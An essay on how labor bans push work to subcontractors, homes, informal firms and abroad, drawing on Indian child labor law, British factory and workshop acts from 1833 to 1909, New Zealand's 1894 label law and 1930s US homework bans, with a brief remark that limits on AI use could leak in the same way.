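# How banned labor practices move to subcontractors, homes, informal firms and foreign suppliers, and what this suggests for limits on AI

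## Leakage defined: when a banned practice moves instead of ending

In December 1996, India's Supreme Court ordered states to punish employers of children in hazardous trades. Labor inspectors then raided workshops in the silk-weaving district of Varanasi, and loom owners and traders began shifting the work to villages and private homes. Human Rights Watch's *The Indian Government's Role* reported in 2003 that inspectors had less reach there and that the law let parents put their own children to work there.

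Leakage occurs when a rule restricting a practice causes it to move to places the rule does not cover or cannot reach. Economists use the word mostly about climate policy, where production may shift from a country that limits carbon emissions to one that does not. Labor law offers a longer record, because governments have restricted who may work, where and for how long since the early nineteenth century. Limits on handing decisions and work to AI systems could also cause leakage, since a company under such a limit could in principle pass the decision to a contractor or a subsidiary abroad.

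### Where the law stops

Every labor law has a coverage boundary, the line between the workplaces, firms, people or acts it governs and those it does not. India's *The Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act, 1986* forbids employing children under fourteen in listed occupations, or in any workshop that uses listed processes. The same section exempts any workshop where the work is "carried on by the occupier with the aid of his family". The ban therefore covers a nine-year-old who winds silk in a factory, but not if the factory owner sends the silk to the child's father and the child winds it at home. Parliament later narrowed this gap. The amended law, *The Child and Adolescent Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act, 1986*, extends the ban to all occupations but still allows a child to help in a family enterprise after school or during vacations if the trade is not hazardous.

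The economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that effective regulation penalizes banks and others inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it, so business moves outside. Private rules can have a similar effect. According to the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, the "zero-tolerance" child labor policies of international companies often push workers under eighteen into hazardous jobs in less regulated sectors, even when those workers are old enough to work legally.

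Several kinds of workplace tend to fall outside a ban's reach. The lead firm is the company that orders and sells a product, whoever makes it. It may hire another company to supply the goods, and that supplier may pass part of the work to a separate firm, called a subcontractor. Some of the work may end up as homework (British sources often call it outwork), which is paid production in the worker's home for a firm or its agent. The International Labour Organization (ILO) treaty *C177 Home Work Convention, 1996* counts a business as the employer whether it gives out the work directly or through an intermediary.

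Unlike a self-employed artisan, a homeworker depends on a firm. According to *Working from Home* (2021), a report by the United Nations' International Labour Organization, the homeworker makes what the firm specifies and neither sells the finished good nor sets its price. In one of the report's examples, an employee of an Istanbul garment factory distributed pieces to about fifty women in nearby neighborhoods, kept the records and decided who got how much.

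An informal firm is a business that is unregistered or in practice outside labor law, tax and inspection. Registered firms also use informal labor. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) describes firms that hire part of their workforce off the books to avoid the costs of regulation, and estimates that informal activity makes up one-third to two-thirds of developing economies.

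### What can follow a ban

A banned practice may end. In 2021 Mexico banned domestic outsourcing, in which another company formally employs the people who do a firm's work on its site. *Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026) found that outsourcing fell and labor's share of income rose, with no effect on employment or output. Work that moved to unregistered shops would be hard to detect in the study's data, a panel survey of manufacturers and matched employer-employee records, but the employment and output figures show no sign of a large shift.

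The practice may instead move to a place the ban does not cover, which is the simplest form of leakage and may break no law. Human Rights Watch described factory owners in the silk, match and beedi (hand-rolled cigarette) trades who contracted with adults for work at home, where the adults' own children helped. The director of an organization in Tamil Nadu told the researchers that prohibited child labor had fallen in the statistics while children did the same work at home full time.

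A third possibility is that the practice continues illegally and in secret. Some adults who wove at home took on other people's children, who were bound to them by a debt, and told inspectors that the children were family. Inspectors said they could tell otherwise from the children's ragged clothes and undernourished bodies. Not all concealment is leakage, though. A former labor commissioner of Karnataka recalled surprise visits in 1998 when employers kept inspectors waiting at each factory door for ten to thirty minutes, presumably while children left by the back. This was not leakage, because the children still worked in the same factories. Production that shifts from a city to villages where inspectors rarely go is leakage, because the work has moved to a place where the law applies but is rarely enforced.

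Employers can also relabel the work by calling an employee a "contractor" who stays at the same bench and does the same job. The ILO calls this a disguised employment relationship, in which the employer treats someone as other than an employee in a way that hides the person's true legal status. Relabeling counts as leakage even though nothing moves physically, because the law draws its boundary around employment status and the worker has crossed it.

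Finally, a ban may lower wages and so cause more people to take up the work. Families that depend on children's earnings may send more children to work when each child earns less. *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* found that after India's 1986 Act, children's wages fell relative to adults' and the relative probability that a child worked rose. This supply response differs from leakage because it adds new workers rather than moving existing work, and closing a gap in the law's coverage will not necessarily prevent it.

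### The leakage rate

How much of a practice escapes matters as much as whether any does. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same fraction works for labor:

*leakage rate = increase in the practice outside the rule's reach ÷ decrease in the practice inside it*

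Suppose a ban ends 1,000 jobs inside the boundary and 400 jobs of the same kind appear outside it. The leakage rate is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4, and the practice has shrunk by 600 jobs overall.

The leakage rate is 0 if none of the banned practice moved elsewhere and 1 if the ban changed only its location. In the summary of its 2003 investigation, Human Rights Watch comes close to alleging a rate of 1, saying that efforts in some regions had driven bonded child labor from factories into households without changing its "prevalence or intensity". But that judgment rests on field interviews in three states, and nobody had counted the children before and after.

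A leakage rate above 1 means the ban has increased the practice it was meant to reduce. Movement alone can cause this only if the work is less productive outside the ban's reach, so that, say, 1,300 people at home replace 1,000 in a factory. Otherwise, the increase must come from a labor supply response. The carbon leakage rate combines movement and market responses. Climate policy can push production abroad, and it can also lower world fuel prices so that other countries burn more. For labor, the two effects are worth separating, and a rate above 1 is a reason to look at wages before attributing the increase to where the ban's boundary was drawn.

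The leakage rate is hard to measure because both its numerator and its denominator are differences from what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes. Suppose the 1,000 inside jobs lost and the 400 outside jobs gained are simple before-and-after counts. If machines would have eliminated 200 of the inside jobs anyway, the ban ended only 800. If growing demand would also have created 300 of the outside jobs anyway, the ban added only 100, and the true rate is 100 ÷ 800, or 0.125. Such counts can also understate the rate. If the ban ended all 1,000 inside jobs, but outside employment would have fallen by 200 without it, the ban added 600 outside jobs and the true rate is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6.

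Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* points out that production moves for many reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in other regions. Climate economists therefore often use models to estimate how much of the movement a policy causes. According to the IPCC, an early model of the Kyoto Protocol gave a leakage rate of 10.5 percent, with a range of 5 to 15 percent depending on the assumptions.

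American temporary work grew much more than changes in dismissal law can explain, so the raw trend is a misleading measure of leakage. Temporary-help agencies supplied about 435,000 workers a day in 1979 and 2.4 million in 1995. Between 1973 and 1995, courts in 46 states made it riskier to dismiss employees, and firms could use agency workers to get around that risk. *Outsourcing at Will* (Autor 2003) used the different timing of these changes across states to estimate their effect. States that recognized an implied contract of continued employment saw about 22 percent more growth in temporary work than they otherwise would have. That accounts for a substantial share of the national increase, but no more than 20 percent.

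### When moving pays

For an employer who would otherwise obey the ban, moving the work pays when

*cost saved outside > cost of moving + (chance of detection × fine)*

The last term is the expected penalty. Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2013), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, model India's child labor ban this way, with a fine multiplied by the probability of an audit. The cost of moving includes more than transport. Quality is harder to control when work is done at home, and most firms that use home workers need an intermediary to carry materials and instructions. Outsourcing every job would let firms escape the cost of dismissals, but Autor argues that they don't do so because workers who expect a short stay do not invest in skills specific to the firm. One manager in a study he cites would let temps take orders but never handle dissatisfied customers.

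A hypothetical silk workshop would have to spend an extra 30,000 rupees a year to replace children with adults. Sending the work to homes avoids that expense but costs 12,000 rupees in deliveries, commission and spoiled cloth. The fine is 20,000 rupees, the maximum in the 1986 Act, and the chance of detection in a home is 5 percent, so the expected penalty is 1,000 rupees. Moving the work therefore saves 30,000 rupees at an expected cost of 13,000, so the owner moves it. To prevent this by penalties alone, the government would have to raise the expected penalty to 18,000 rupees, which would take either a 90 percent chance of detection at the existing fine or a fine of 360,000 rupees at the existing chance of detection. If the law exempts homes, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

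The owner could also stay put and break the law, which saves the same 30,000 rupees without the cost of moving. Moving is the better choice only if the expected penalty in the workshop exceeds 13,000 rupees. With a fine of 20,000 rupees, that requires a chance of detection above 65 percent. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. When nobody enforces a ban, employers violate it openly, and leakage begins only when enforcement inside the boundary becomes a serious threat.

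The contrast between two Indian silk towns fits this. In Varanasi, where there had been raids, children stopped working when they saw strangers, and production moved into homes. Employers in Kanchipuram, where the law was apparently not enforced, showed Human Rights Watch the children at their looms and talked freely about bonding them.

The official penalties look too small to have caused any work to move. Ministry of Labour data for 1996–97, which Human Rights Watch could not verify, show 13,090 inspections, 509 violations, 374 prosecutions and 14 convictions. Even if every conviction had brought the maximum fine, the fines would have averaged about 550 rupees per violation found. In Karnataka, the fines collected between 1997 and 2001 averaged about 210 rupees per child detected.

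Enforcement in Varanasi, however, was stricter than average. Its deputy labor commissioner reported about 575 prosecutions after the Supreme Court's decision, with 160 employers convicted and sentenced to three months. Nearly all the prosecutions began between August 1997 and March 1999. Employers weigh the local risk as they perceive it, and in Varanasi they had reason to fear prison, at least for a while.

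### Hard cases

A banned practice can leak even when the firm using it closes rather than moves. This happens if a rival outside the boundary takes over the firm's orders and uses the practice, but not if a law-abiding competitor takes them. Aiyar (2014) measured a similar shift in British banking. When regulated banks cut lending under tighter capital rules, branches of foreign banks that were exempt from those rules lent more. This happened both among competitors and within single banking groups, and branches in the same group as a regulated bank responded roughly twice as strongly as other branches. In Mexico, an earlier version of the study by Estefan and colleagues found that the outsourcing ban made firms more likely to leave the market, yet output and employment held up. That looks more like compliant firms picking up the business than like leakage.

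Mechanization ends the practice, whatever happens to the workers who lose their jobs. India's Central Silk Board promoted reeling machines that did not depend on child labor, but they were expensive and hardly anyone used them. If the ban had caused the machines to spread, the jobs they replaced would count in the denominator of the fraction but not the numerator. If the machines had spread because they became cheap, those jobs would be left out of the calculation, since the ban would not have ended them.

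Homework that began before a law and continued after it is not leakage. It is easily mistaken for leakage because homework is old and very common. The ILO estimates that some 260 million people, 7.9 percent of world employment, worked from home in some form before the COVID-19 pandemic. One Varanasi trader with about 250 weavers told Human Rights Watch that he had no factories and that all the work took place in houses. On its own, his remark could equally describe work that had moved into houses or work that had always been there. A study sponsored by India's National Labour Institute is better evidence of leakage, because it reported a shift from urban to rural weaving and attributed it largely to fear of the raids.

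A practice may also become milder as it moves. If 1,000 children working twelve hours a day leave the factories and 400 start working six hours a day at home, the leakage rate is 0.4 in jobs but 0.2 in hours. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose of the ban, but the numerator and denominator must use the same unit. The work can also become harsher. Some Indian officials warned that enforcement would push children into more marginal and dangerous occupations.

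Even when a banned practice moves, the ban may do more good than harm. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2022) describes a model by Begenau and Landvoigt in which stricter capital requirements for banks enlarge the less regulated "shadow" sector and make it riskier. In the model, this added risk is small compared with the reduction in risk at regulated banks, so the financial system as a whole becomes more stable.

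## Where British factory law stopped: small workshops and family homes, 1833 to 1909

Parliament extended British factory law in steps between 1833 and 1909, and at almost every step officials described what was happening just outside what the law covered. Their reports show clearly which workplaces escaped the law, but it is harder to establish whether the law had caused work to move there.

The earliest acts covered textile mills and had almost no effect, because they left inspection to local magistrates, who neglected it. The act of 1833 gave the job to Crown inspectors. There were only four, but their reports for 1835 showed that one mill owner in eleven had been convicted of breaking the act, according to Jeans in *Factory Act Legislation* (1892). Owners who wanted longer hours could get them without moving the work. They called children in and sent them out several times a day in staggered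 shifts, so that an inspector could not tell how long any one child had worked. In 1850 Parliament fixed a normal day of ten and a half hours for women and young people in textile factories, and Jeans dates effective regulation from then.

Children worked long hours at home before 1833. In 1815, a parliamentary committee on cotton mills heard that hand-loom weavers' children worked longer hours, and in worse conditions, in their parents' cottages than children did in the mills. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, thought this was probably true.

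### The Children's Employment Commission

Between 1862 and 1866 a government commission investigated child labor in trades that the textile acts did not cover. It found that only 4,063 of the about 120,000 people in English hosiery, or 3.4 percent, came under the Factory Act. Many of the others knitted on hand frames in houses and small shops, or sewed the pieces together at home. Some children started before they were four. Mothers pinned them to their knees and slapped them to keep them awake, and on Thursdays and Fridays the children worked until eleven or midnight.

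The hosiery figures, though, measure how much of the trade the law covered, not how much work it drove out of factories. Steam-powered frames arrived only in 1846, so most of this work had never been done in factories.

Birmingham's metal trades gave a better idea of what partial regulation might do, because large factories and tiny workshops there made the same goods. Children in the workshops started younger and worked longer hours. The commissioners concluded, in Hutchins and Harrison's summary, that regulating only the factories would "put a premium on the abuses" in the workshops. They recommended that the law cover workshops of every size. In lace and hosiery, they wanted it to cover even private houses where children worked only for their parents, barring children under eight from work and limiting those under thirteen to six hours a day.

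### Where each act drew its line

Parliament first responded in 1864 with a law covering six trades, including pottery, match making and fustian cutting. Many cutters of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, worked at home. The law defined a factory as any place where people in these trades worked "for hire". A cutter's own children were unpaid, so they did not work for hire. An inspector named Baker reported in 1867 that a cutter who worked only with his family could work all night, while one who hired one or two women had to stop at six in the evening. The cutters resented this a good deal.

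Two acts in 1867 extended regulation to most other manufacturing. One classed premises with fifty or more workers as factories, along with premises of any size in certain trades. The other, the Workshops Regulation Act, set looser rules for smaller places. A firm could often avoid the stricter rules by cutting its workforce below fifty, as with the size thresholds in many modern labor laws.

The 1867 workshop act closed the fustian cutters' gap by counting children as employed whether or not their parents paid them. But it created another gap, because a room counted as a workshop only if the employer had "the right of access or control" over it. A mother who set her daughter to sew at home was an employer who controlled the room, so the act limited the daughter's hours. The warehouse that sent shirts to the mother had no right to enter her home, so the act did not cover the mother's own work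 for the warehouse. The 1864 law had covered homeworkers like her, though not unpaid family members. Hutchins and Harrison could not tell whether Parliament had meant to leave the homeworkers out of the 1867 act.

The workshop rules were also hard to enforce. Factories had to fit women's ten and a half hours of work into a fixed twelve-hour period, so any woman at work after it ended was working illegally. Workshops could schedule the hours at any time between five in the morning and nine at night, so an inspector who found women sewing at eight in the evening had not shown that the workshop was breaking the law.

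Parliament at first left workshop inspection to the town authorities, and hardly any of them did it. Liverpool, Birmingham and Bristol took no steps, and Sheffield refused outright. One manufacturer who sat on a local board told Baker that the board had threatened to dismiss any official who gave information about workshops. Leek appointed an inspector who did the job well, so local inspection could work. In 1871 Parliament handed workshops to the factory inspectors, whose list of workplaces had grown from 30,000 in 1867 to 110,000. The inspectors made time for workshops by neglecting their regular visits to factories, so extending the law to workshops weakened its enforcement in factories.

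A commission that reviewed the whole system in 1876 recommended giving workshops the same hours as factories, but wished to "interfere as little as possible with the habits and arrangements of families". The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* largely followed this advice. It also stopped classifying workplaces by whether they had fifty workers. With some exceptions, a workplace was now a factory if it used mechanical power and a workshop if it did not.

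The act also had separate rules for the "domestic workshop", a home without mechanical power where only members of the resident family worked. Adults there could work any hours, and the act's sanitary rules did not apply. If the family refused entry, an inspector needed written authority from the Home Secretary or a magistrate. The Industrial Law Committee's *Legislation Affecting the Conditions of Employment* (1900) gives the maximum fine for illegally employing a protected worker during the day as £3 in an ordinary workshop and £1 in a domestic one. The act fully exempted straw plaiting, pillow-lace making and glove making at home, along with any work that a family did at irregular intervals and that was not its main source of income.

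A workplace could gain or lose an exemption when one person joined or left. Workshops that employed women but nobody under eighteen were also exempt from the sanitary rules of 1878, so a shop with twenty men and women and one seventeen-year-old girl had to obey those rules only until the girl left. A family lost its exemption if it took in a seventeen-year-old from outside to help.

In Sheffield, legal protection also depended on who rented the workbench. Hand file cutters, who were at high risk of lead poisoning, worked at benches called stocks, and shed owners often rented each stock to a different person. The workshop law did not protect a woman who rented her own stock, because she had no employer in the room. It did protect the woman at the next stock if an employer had rented it for her, even when both were cutting files for the same firm. A government committee on dangerous trades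 warned in 1898 that this could "bring the law into ridicule". The renting was a custom of the trade, so it may not have been leakage, but a firm trying to avoid the law could have copied it.

### The sweating system and the search for hidden workshops

In the 1880s the "sweating system" became a public scandal. In the usual account, a clothing warehouse gave work to a contractor, the "sweater", who got it done cheaply in a back room or passed it on to people working at home. Blackburn, in *Princesses and Sweated-Wage Slaves Go Well Together* (2002), argues that subcontracting was a symptom of sweating, not its cause. Wholesalers generally gave the work of making trousers, shirts and matchboxes directly to some of the worst-paid workers, while subcontracting also occurred in engineering and shipbuilding, where sweating was rare.

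Inspectors had little power over such places. In 1884 three of them visited 1,478 workshops in the East End of London. They had no authority at all in 724 and none over sanitary conditions in another 387, together three-quarters of the total.

A House of Lords select committee was set up in 1888 and made its final report in 1890. It identified sweating by low pay, excessive hours and insanitary conditions, according to the University of Warwick's *What were 'sweated' industries?*. Hutchins and Harrison report that all three were worst in the kinds of workshop that Parliament had exempted in 1878. This pattern is consistent with leakage, but also with Parliament having exempted workplaces that were already the poorest.

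Inspectors told the committee that they found these workshops largely by chance, because nobody had to report opening one. When Manchester's officials searched one district in 1888, they found 129 workshops, only 56 of them on the factory inspectors' register. An act of 1891 therefore made workshops notify the inspectors. It also ended the special exemption for women's workshops, let inspectors enter domestic workshops without a warrant, and allowed the Home Secretary to make firms in chosen trades keep lists of people who worked for them off the premises.

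From 1895 firms had to send in these lists twice a year. If an inspector certified a homeworker's room as unhealthy, the firm that supplied the work got a month's notice and could then be fined £10, even though it had no right to enter the room.

The lists often went to the wrong officials. Factory inspectors received them, but local health officers were responsible for conditions in homes, and many London homeworkers lived in a different district from the firm that employed them. Islington voluntarily passed names to other districts and received few in return. Parliament did not require local authorities to exchange names until 1901.

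The number of registered workshops rose from 86,915 in 1893 to 122,274 in 1897, partly because inspectors discovered old workshops they had missed.

In 1900 the Industrial Law Committee made a rough estimate of how many people in the clothing trades were still missing from the factory returns. The 1891 census had counted 1,048,681 people in these trades. The returns for 1896 accounted for 617,139, made up of 491,476 workers and one employer for each of 125,663 workplaces. The difference was 431,542 people, or 41 percent of the census count.

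The committee gave several reasons to think this figure was too high. Many workplaces had more than one owner. Men-only workshops, common in tailoring and bootmaking, did not have to report their workers. About a quarter of all registered workshops sent no return for 1896, and the census included unemployed people. The two sources also grouped trades differently and were five years apart.

The committee did not mention that the count of 125,663 clothing workplaces is hard to believe. Only 81,669 workshops of all kinds made returns in 1896, so the count would have had to include some 44,000 clothing factories. If it also covered other trades, the committee subtracted too many employers and the gap was wider, not narrower. Either way, an estimate for a single date cannot show whether anyone had moved.

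### Did the acts push work into homes?

The historian James Schmiechen thinks regulation pushed work into unregulated places, at least in London's clothing trades. According to Kinnear's (1985) review of his book *Sweated Industries and Sweated Labour*, he argues that the workshop act of 1867 set such strict requirements that work moved from regulated factories and workshops to "sweating dens", even though the authorities did not enforce the act.

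Inspectors enforced the factory act of the same year, so large firms could gain by passing work to small ones. An unenforced rule gives employers little reason to do this, as Kanchipuram's silk trade showed. The 1876 commission wrote that the laxer workshop law "causes the larger establishments to farm out work among the smaller". One member, the Irish politician known as the O'Conor Don, warned that stricter rules for workshops would drive work into homes. He argued that dressmaking, tailoring and shoemaking could move easily, whereas factory work had to stay with its machinery.

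The contrast between trades fits his argument. Cotton spinning stayed in the mills under the strictest rules, while needlework remained scattered through London's workshops and homes. But the needle trades also had many people willing to sew at home for very low pay, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of cheap labor.

The order of events is evidence against the law as the original cause of sweated work. Blackburn dates public concern about sweated needlewomen to 1843, when *Punch* printed Thomas Hood's poem about a seamstress sewing day and night for starvation wages. A few years later the journalist Henry Mayhew described tailors and shoemakers who had lost their places in masters' workshops and now worked at home, often with their families. Parliament did not regulate the clothing trades until 1867.

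Employers had their own reasons to use homes. In the early 1860s a witness told the Children's Employment Commission that steam power would spread in the clothing trades only if "outdoor labour", meaning homework, became scarce. At the wages then paid, hand sewing was often cheaper. The sewing machine drew women into factories, including an army clothing works with more than a thousand employees, but it also worked well in a back room. Schmiechen holds that mechanized homework, rather than the factory, replaced London's skilled artisans. He also lists foreign competition, weak unions and a growing market for cheap clothes among the causes of sweating. Kinnear fairly complains that Schmiechen does not establish how much each cause mattered.

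Seasonal demand probably strengthened the law's effect. The manager of an aid association for dressmakers told the same commission that fashionable houses needed at least fourteen hours a day at the height of the London season, unless they were very well run and had excellent senior staff. A limit on hours is most restrictive in such weeks, and sending the extra work home was an obvious way around it. The 1876 commission expected a rigid ban on overtime to push rush orders into "the ill-ventilated bedrooms of the workers", and partly for that reason recommended allowing overtime in such trades.

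Hutchins and Harrison put more weight on cheap labor. They saw many home industries as survivals of older methods, protected from better-equipped factories by low pay and gaps in the law. If they were right, there could have been leakage without any jobs moving. The numerator of the leakage rate should include existing home work that factories would have replaced if regulation had not raised their running costs.

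The acts did not create home-based clothing work, but they probably preserved some that would otherwise have disappeared and pushed some new work into homes. Nobody can measure this effect because nobody counted homeworkers before and after each act.

### New Zealand's label

New Zealand tried to make clothing produced in private homes harder to sell. Factory owners had complained about competitors who gave out cloth to home workers, and an act of 1894 required a label on textile goods made this way. The Prime Minister told the House that buyers would then know the risk to their health and could choose to support the factories. A labeled garment would presumably sell for less, which would make sending work outside less profitable for a clothing firm.

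Under the same act, a workplace needed only two workers, rather than three, to count as a factory. A mother and daughter, or two sisters, could therefore register their home as a factory and leave off the label. In 1896 Edward Tregear, who headed the Department of Labour, reported that the system had practically stopped home manufacture.

Tregear was judging a law that his own department administered, and homes registered as factories may no longer have counted as "home manufacture" even though the same women still sewed in the same rooms. Even so, this relabeling did less harm than the British exemptions, because inspectors could visit a registered home. Some evasion evidently continued. An 1896 amendment banned homeworkers from subletting their work and stopped factory employees from taking work home at night.

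### A minimum wage for homework

British reformers eventually turned from working conditions to pay. In 1906 the *Daily News* put sweated workers on show in London's West End, where nearly 30,000 people came to watch them work. Two years later, a parliamentary committee on home work reported that many women who worked at home earned too little for even the most meagre living. Poor pay also undermined the older rules, because a woman who earned so little had to work very long hours and had little time or energy left to keep the room clean.

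The Trade Boards Act of 1909 set up boards of employers and workers, with some government appointees, to fix minimum wages. It began with chain making, box making, lace finishing and ready-made clothing, and it covered homeworkers as well as factory workers. Because homeworkers were paid by the piece, the parliamentary committee had proposed that a board first set a minimum hourly rate, then set piece rates at which an average worker would earn at least that much. Under such a rule, a firm that used homeworkers could still save on rent and avoid the limits on factory hours, but it would have to pay the minimum wage.

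Chain making came first. Women in the trade commonly earned 5 shillings or 5s. 6d. for a hard week's work. In 1910 their board set a standard of 11s. 3d. for 54 hours, or two and a half pence an hour, which at least doubled the pay of many of them. Hutchins and Harrison, writing soon afterward, expected some temporary unemployment, because dealers had rushed to place orders in 1909 before prices rose. Schmiechen concludes that the boards raised wages before, during and after the First World War, and that in the early 1920s pay in their trades fell more slowly than elsewhere.

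Coverage now depended on the trade, and most low-paid trades were not covered. The act reached fewer than 250,000 workers, according to Blackburn. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of it, acknowledged that a third of the British workforce would count as "sweated" if the word meant earning less than a pound a week.

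## Homework in the United States: from regulation to prohibition

A minimum wage for homework, such as Britain's trade boards began setting in 1910, is hard to enforce without knowing how long each homeworker has worked. American officials tried to determine these hours in the 1930s and early 1940s, concluded that they could not, and banned homework in seven industries.

The states were the first to try to restrict homework. In 1884 New York banned cigar making in tenement homes in its largest cities, but a year later the state's highest court struck the law down as an invasion of the cigar maker's liberty and property. By 1904 twelve states had milder laws, which typically required permits for employers or inspections of the rooms. *Industrial Home Work Under the National Recovery Administration* (Skinner, 1936) explained how a manufacturer could escape such laws by sending the work to another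 state. New York's law, for example, did not apply to work done in another state, and that state's law did not apply to a manufacturer in New York. City firms were sending more and more homework to farming states that saw no need to regulate it.

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 offered a way around this problem by letting each industry draw up a national code with minimum wages and maximum hours. Employers who agreed to pay more in their factories did not want to compete with rivals who used lower-paid homeworkers, and by 1934, 107 codes had rules on homework. Ninety banned it, ten restricted it or phased it out, and seven allowed it but provided for wage or piece rates. Two bureaus of the Department of Labor studied both regulation and prohibition.

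### Why a wage floor is hard to enforce in a home

A firm that gives out homework knows how many pieces come back, but not how long they took. It therefore pays by the piece, and the worker's hourly wage depends on her speed:

*hourly wage = piece rate × pieces finished per hour*

Suppose the minimum is 40 cents an hour, and a firm pays 4 cents a piece because a skilled woman in its factory can finish ten an hour. A homeworker who finishes six an hour earns only 24 cents, so the firm owes her another 16 cents for each hour. If she finishes 240 pieces in a week, she has worked 40 hours for $9.60. But if her record book lists 24 hours, her pay works out to 40 cents an hour, and an inspector who checks the books will find nothing wrong.

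She has a reason to write down 24 hours. A 1942 federal investigation of the knitwear industry, which the D.C. Circuit described in *International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union v. Donovan* (1983), found that homeworkers feared losing the work if they seemed too slow to earn the minimum wage. Even honest workers had trouble tracking their hours because they stopped so often to look after the household.

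Changing designs made it hard to set a fair piece rate. One lace-cutting firm handled 300 designs in six months, each with a different rate. According to the evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court embroidery case *Gemsco, Inc. v. Walling* (1945), 80 of 211 firms set their home rates by arbitrary estimate. Another 73 timed a factory worker, who might be unusually skilled, and only 40 timed any homeworkers.

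Federal officials considered setting the rates themselves. To guarantee every homeworker the minimum wage, they would have had to base each rate on the slowest worker, which they thought no business could afford. The alternative was to set a separate rate for every worker on every task.

A payroll usually listed one person even when a whole family did the work. Skinner's investigators visited 1,473 families in 28 industries where homework was still legal, and in nearly 40 percent of the families at least two people shared the work. In one family, a mother, her married daughter and three younger children, aged 14 to 18, cut lace for a combined 80 hours in a week and received $5, or about 6 cents an hour. Children under 16 made up 8 percent of the homeworkers in the study, and Skinner suspected that parents had concealed others.

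The lace industry tried harder than any other to regulate homework. The body that ran its code set piece rates meant to yield the minimum hourly wage and required regular records, and some firms made parents sign a promise that their children would not help. But only about a tenth of the homeworkers earned that wage, and a third earned less than half of it. The record-keeping rule led to much false reporting. Children under 16 made up 8 percent of lace homeworkers, the same share as in the study as a whole.

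Inspecting homework was also slow. A regional director testified in the knitwear investigation that an inspector could finish one or two factory cases a week, while a homework case took two weeks to two months. Employers could leave names off the payroll, and poor families moved often. When inspectors proved underpayment, manufacturers frequently blamed their contractors, and the responsible party was often bankrupt before the government won its case.

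### What happened to the work under the bans

The codes lasted only until May 27, 1935, when the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Recovery Act because it gave government power to private interests (Grossman, *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*). That summer, investigators began asking manufacturers what they had done while homework was illegal.

*Prohibition of Industrial Home Work in Selected Industries* (Skinner, 1938) covered 117 firms and 505 families in five industries and four eastern states. The bans had been in force for about 17 months in men's clothing and jewelry, but for less than five months in tag making. Ninety-three of the firms had brought at least some of their homeworkers into the factory. Three had brought the work in without hiring anyone, and four had passed it to contractors who opened shops. The remaining 17 had brought no work inside.

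The table gives the numbers for the 108 firms that supplied them. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Industry | Homeworkers before the ban | Factory jobs after it | Share | Jobs missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 2,301 | 2,153 | 93.6% | 148 |
| Men's neckwear | 834 | 435 | 52.2% | 399 |
| Tags | 518 | 248 | 47.9% | 270 |
| Artificial flowers | 471 | 168 | 35.7% | 303 |
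| Jewelry | 1,228 | 90 | 7.3% | 1,138 |
| All five | 5,352 | 3,094 | 57.8% | 2,258 |

A scanned copy of the study appears to give the overall share as 67.8 percent, but the columns add up and division gives 57.8.

The table compares numbers of jobs and does not track individual people. About a third of the firms that brought work inside filled only half of the new jobs with their own homeworkers. One homeworker's payroll entry could also represent several people. The 505 families had included 1,211 homeworkers, of whom 277 found factory jobs.

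The missing jobs were 42 percent of the original total, but this figure can't be used as the leakage rate because half of those jobs were in jewelry, where demand had collapsed. Five jewelry firms with about 500 homeworkers had sent out only their cheap lines, which stopped selling because of a change in women's dress and competition from Japan. These homeworkers would have had little or no work even without the ban, so their jobs don't count as leakage. The ban did contribute to some of the losses. One manufacturer, whose roughly 500 homeworkers restrung unfashionable bead necklaces, closed when homework became illegal and admitted that only their low wages had kept the business going.

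Machines replaced other kinds of homework. Tag makers strung their standard products by machine and kept hand stringing for the less common varieties. Clothing firms switched almost entirely to machine-made buttonholes and used more machines to sew down seams. Skinner thought firms would have adopted the machines eventually, but that the ban may have sped up the change. Where it did, the ban eliminated the homework rather than moving it elsewhere.

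In neckwear and artificial flowers, a good deal of homework continued. A presidential order of May 1934 allowed people to obtain certificates to keep working at home if they were disabled, too old to adjust to a factory, or needed at home to care for an invalid. One neckwear firm that had employed 40 homeworkers took six into its factory and obtained certificates for 30. Neckwear firms reported 138 certified workers in total, equal to about a third of the industry's missing jobs. Flower makers reported 73, equal to about a quarter of theirs.

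Leakage occurred when uncertified people did homework under a certified worker's exemption, rather than when certified workers did their own. A member of the body that ran the flower industry's code had received complaints that firms urged certified workers to take more work than they could do and share it with neighbors. In Pennsylvania, the neckwear industry had employed 2 percent of reported homeworkers before the ban but accounted for more than 30 percent of workers with certificates.

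Some firms ignored the ban. One flower manufacturer gave factory employees work to pass on to their friends and relatives. The employees picked it up in the evening, several blocks from the factory, and left the finished flowers in subway parcel lockers. This was leakage only to the extent that the work went to new people, whom inspectors were less likely to find.

At least one firm moved production of a line of goods to a factory abroad. Whether this was leakage depends on the purpose of the ban. The move ended homework on those goods, but if the ban was meant to stop very low pay, such pay may have continued abroad.

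Nobody counted the jobs that continued as homework after the bans. Even if all the missing neckwear and flower jobs did, legally or not, they would have totaled 702, or 13 percent of the original total. Unreported homework in the other three industries could raise that figure. The bans still seem to have reduced homework substantially, because its volume rose sharply after the Supreme Court struck down the codes, and fashion and machinery are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

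Men's clothing did best, which Skinner largely credited to a strong union that helped enforce the code. Investigators heard almost no complaints of illegal homework in the industry. Union members in the factories can notice when work leaves the building, and they lose wages if it does. Clothing firms had also had more than a year to adjust, but so had jewelry firms.

Workers who moved into factories earned far more. Median earnings were 14 cents an hour for homeworkers just before the bans and 44 cents for factory workers doing the same operations. The codes had raised factory wages, so the bans do not explain the whole difference. Still, in 80 percent of the families where someone moved from homework to factory work, that person alone earned more than the whole family had earned at home.

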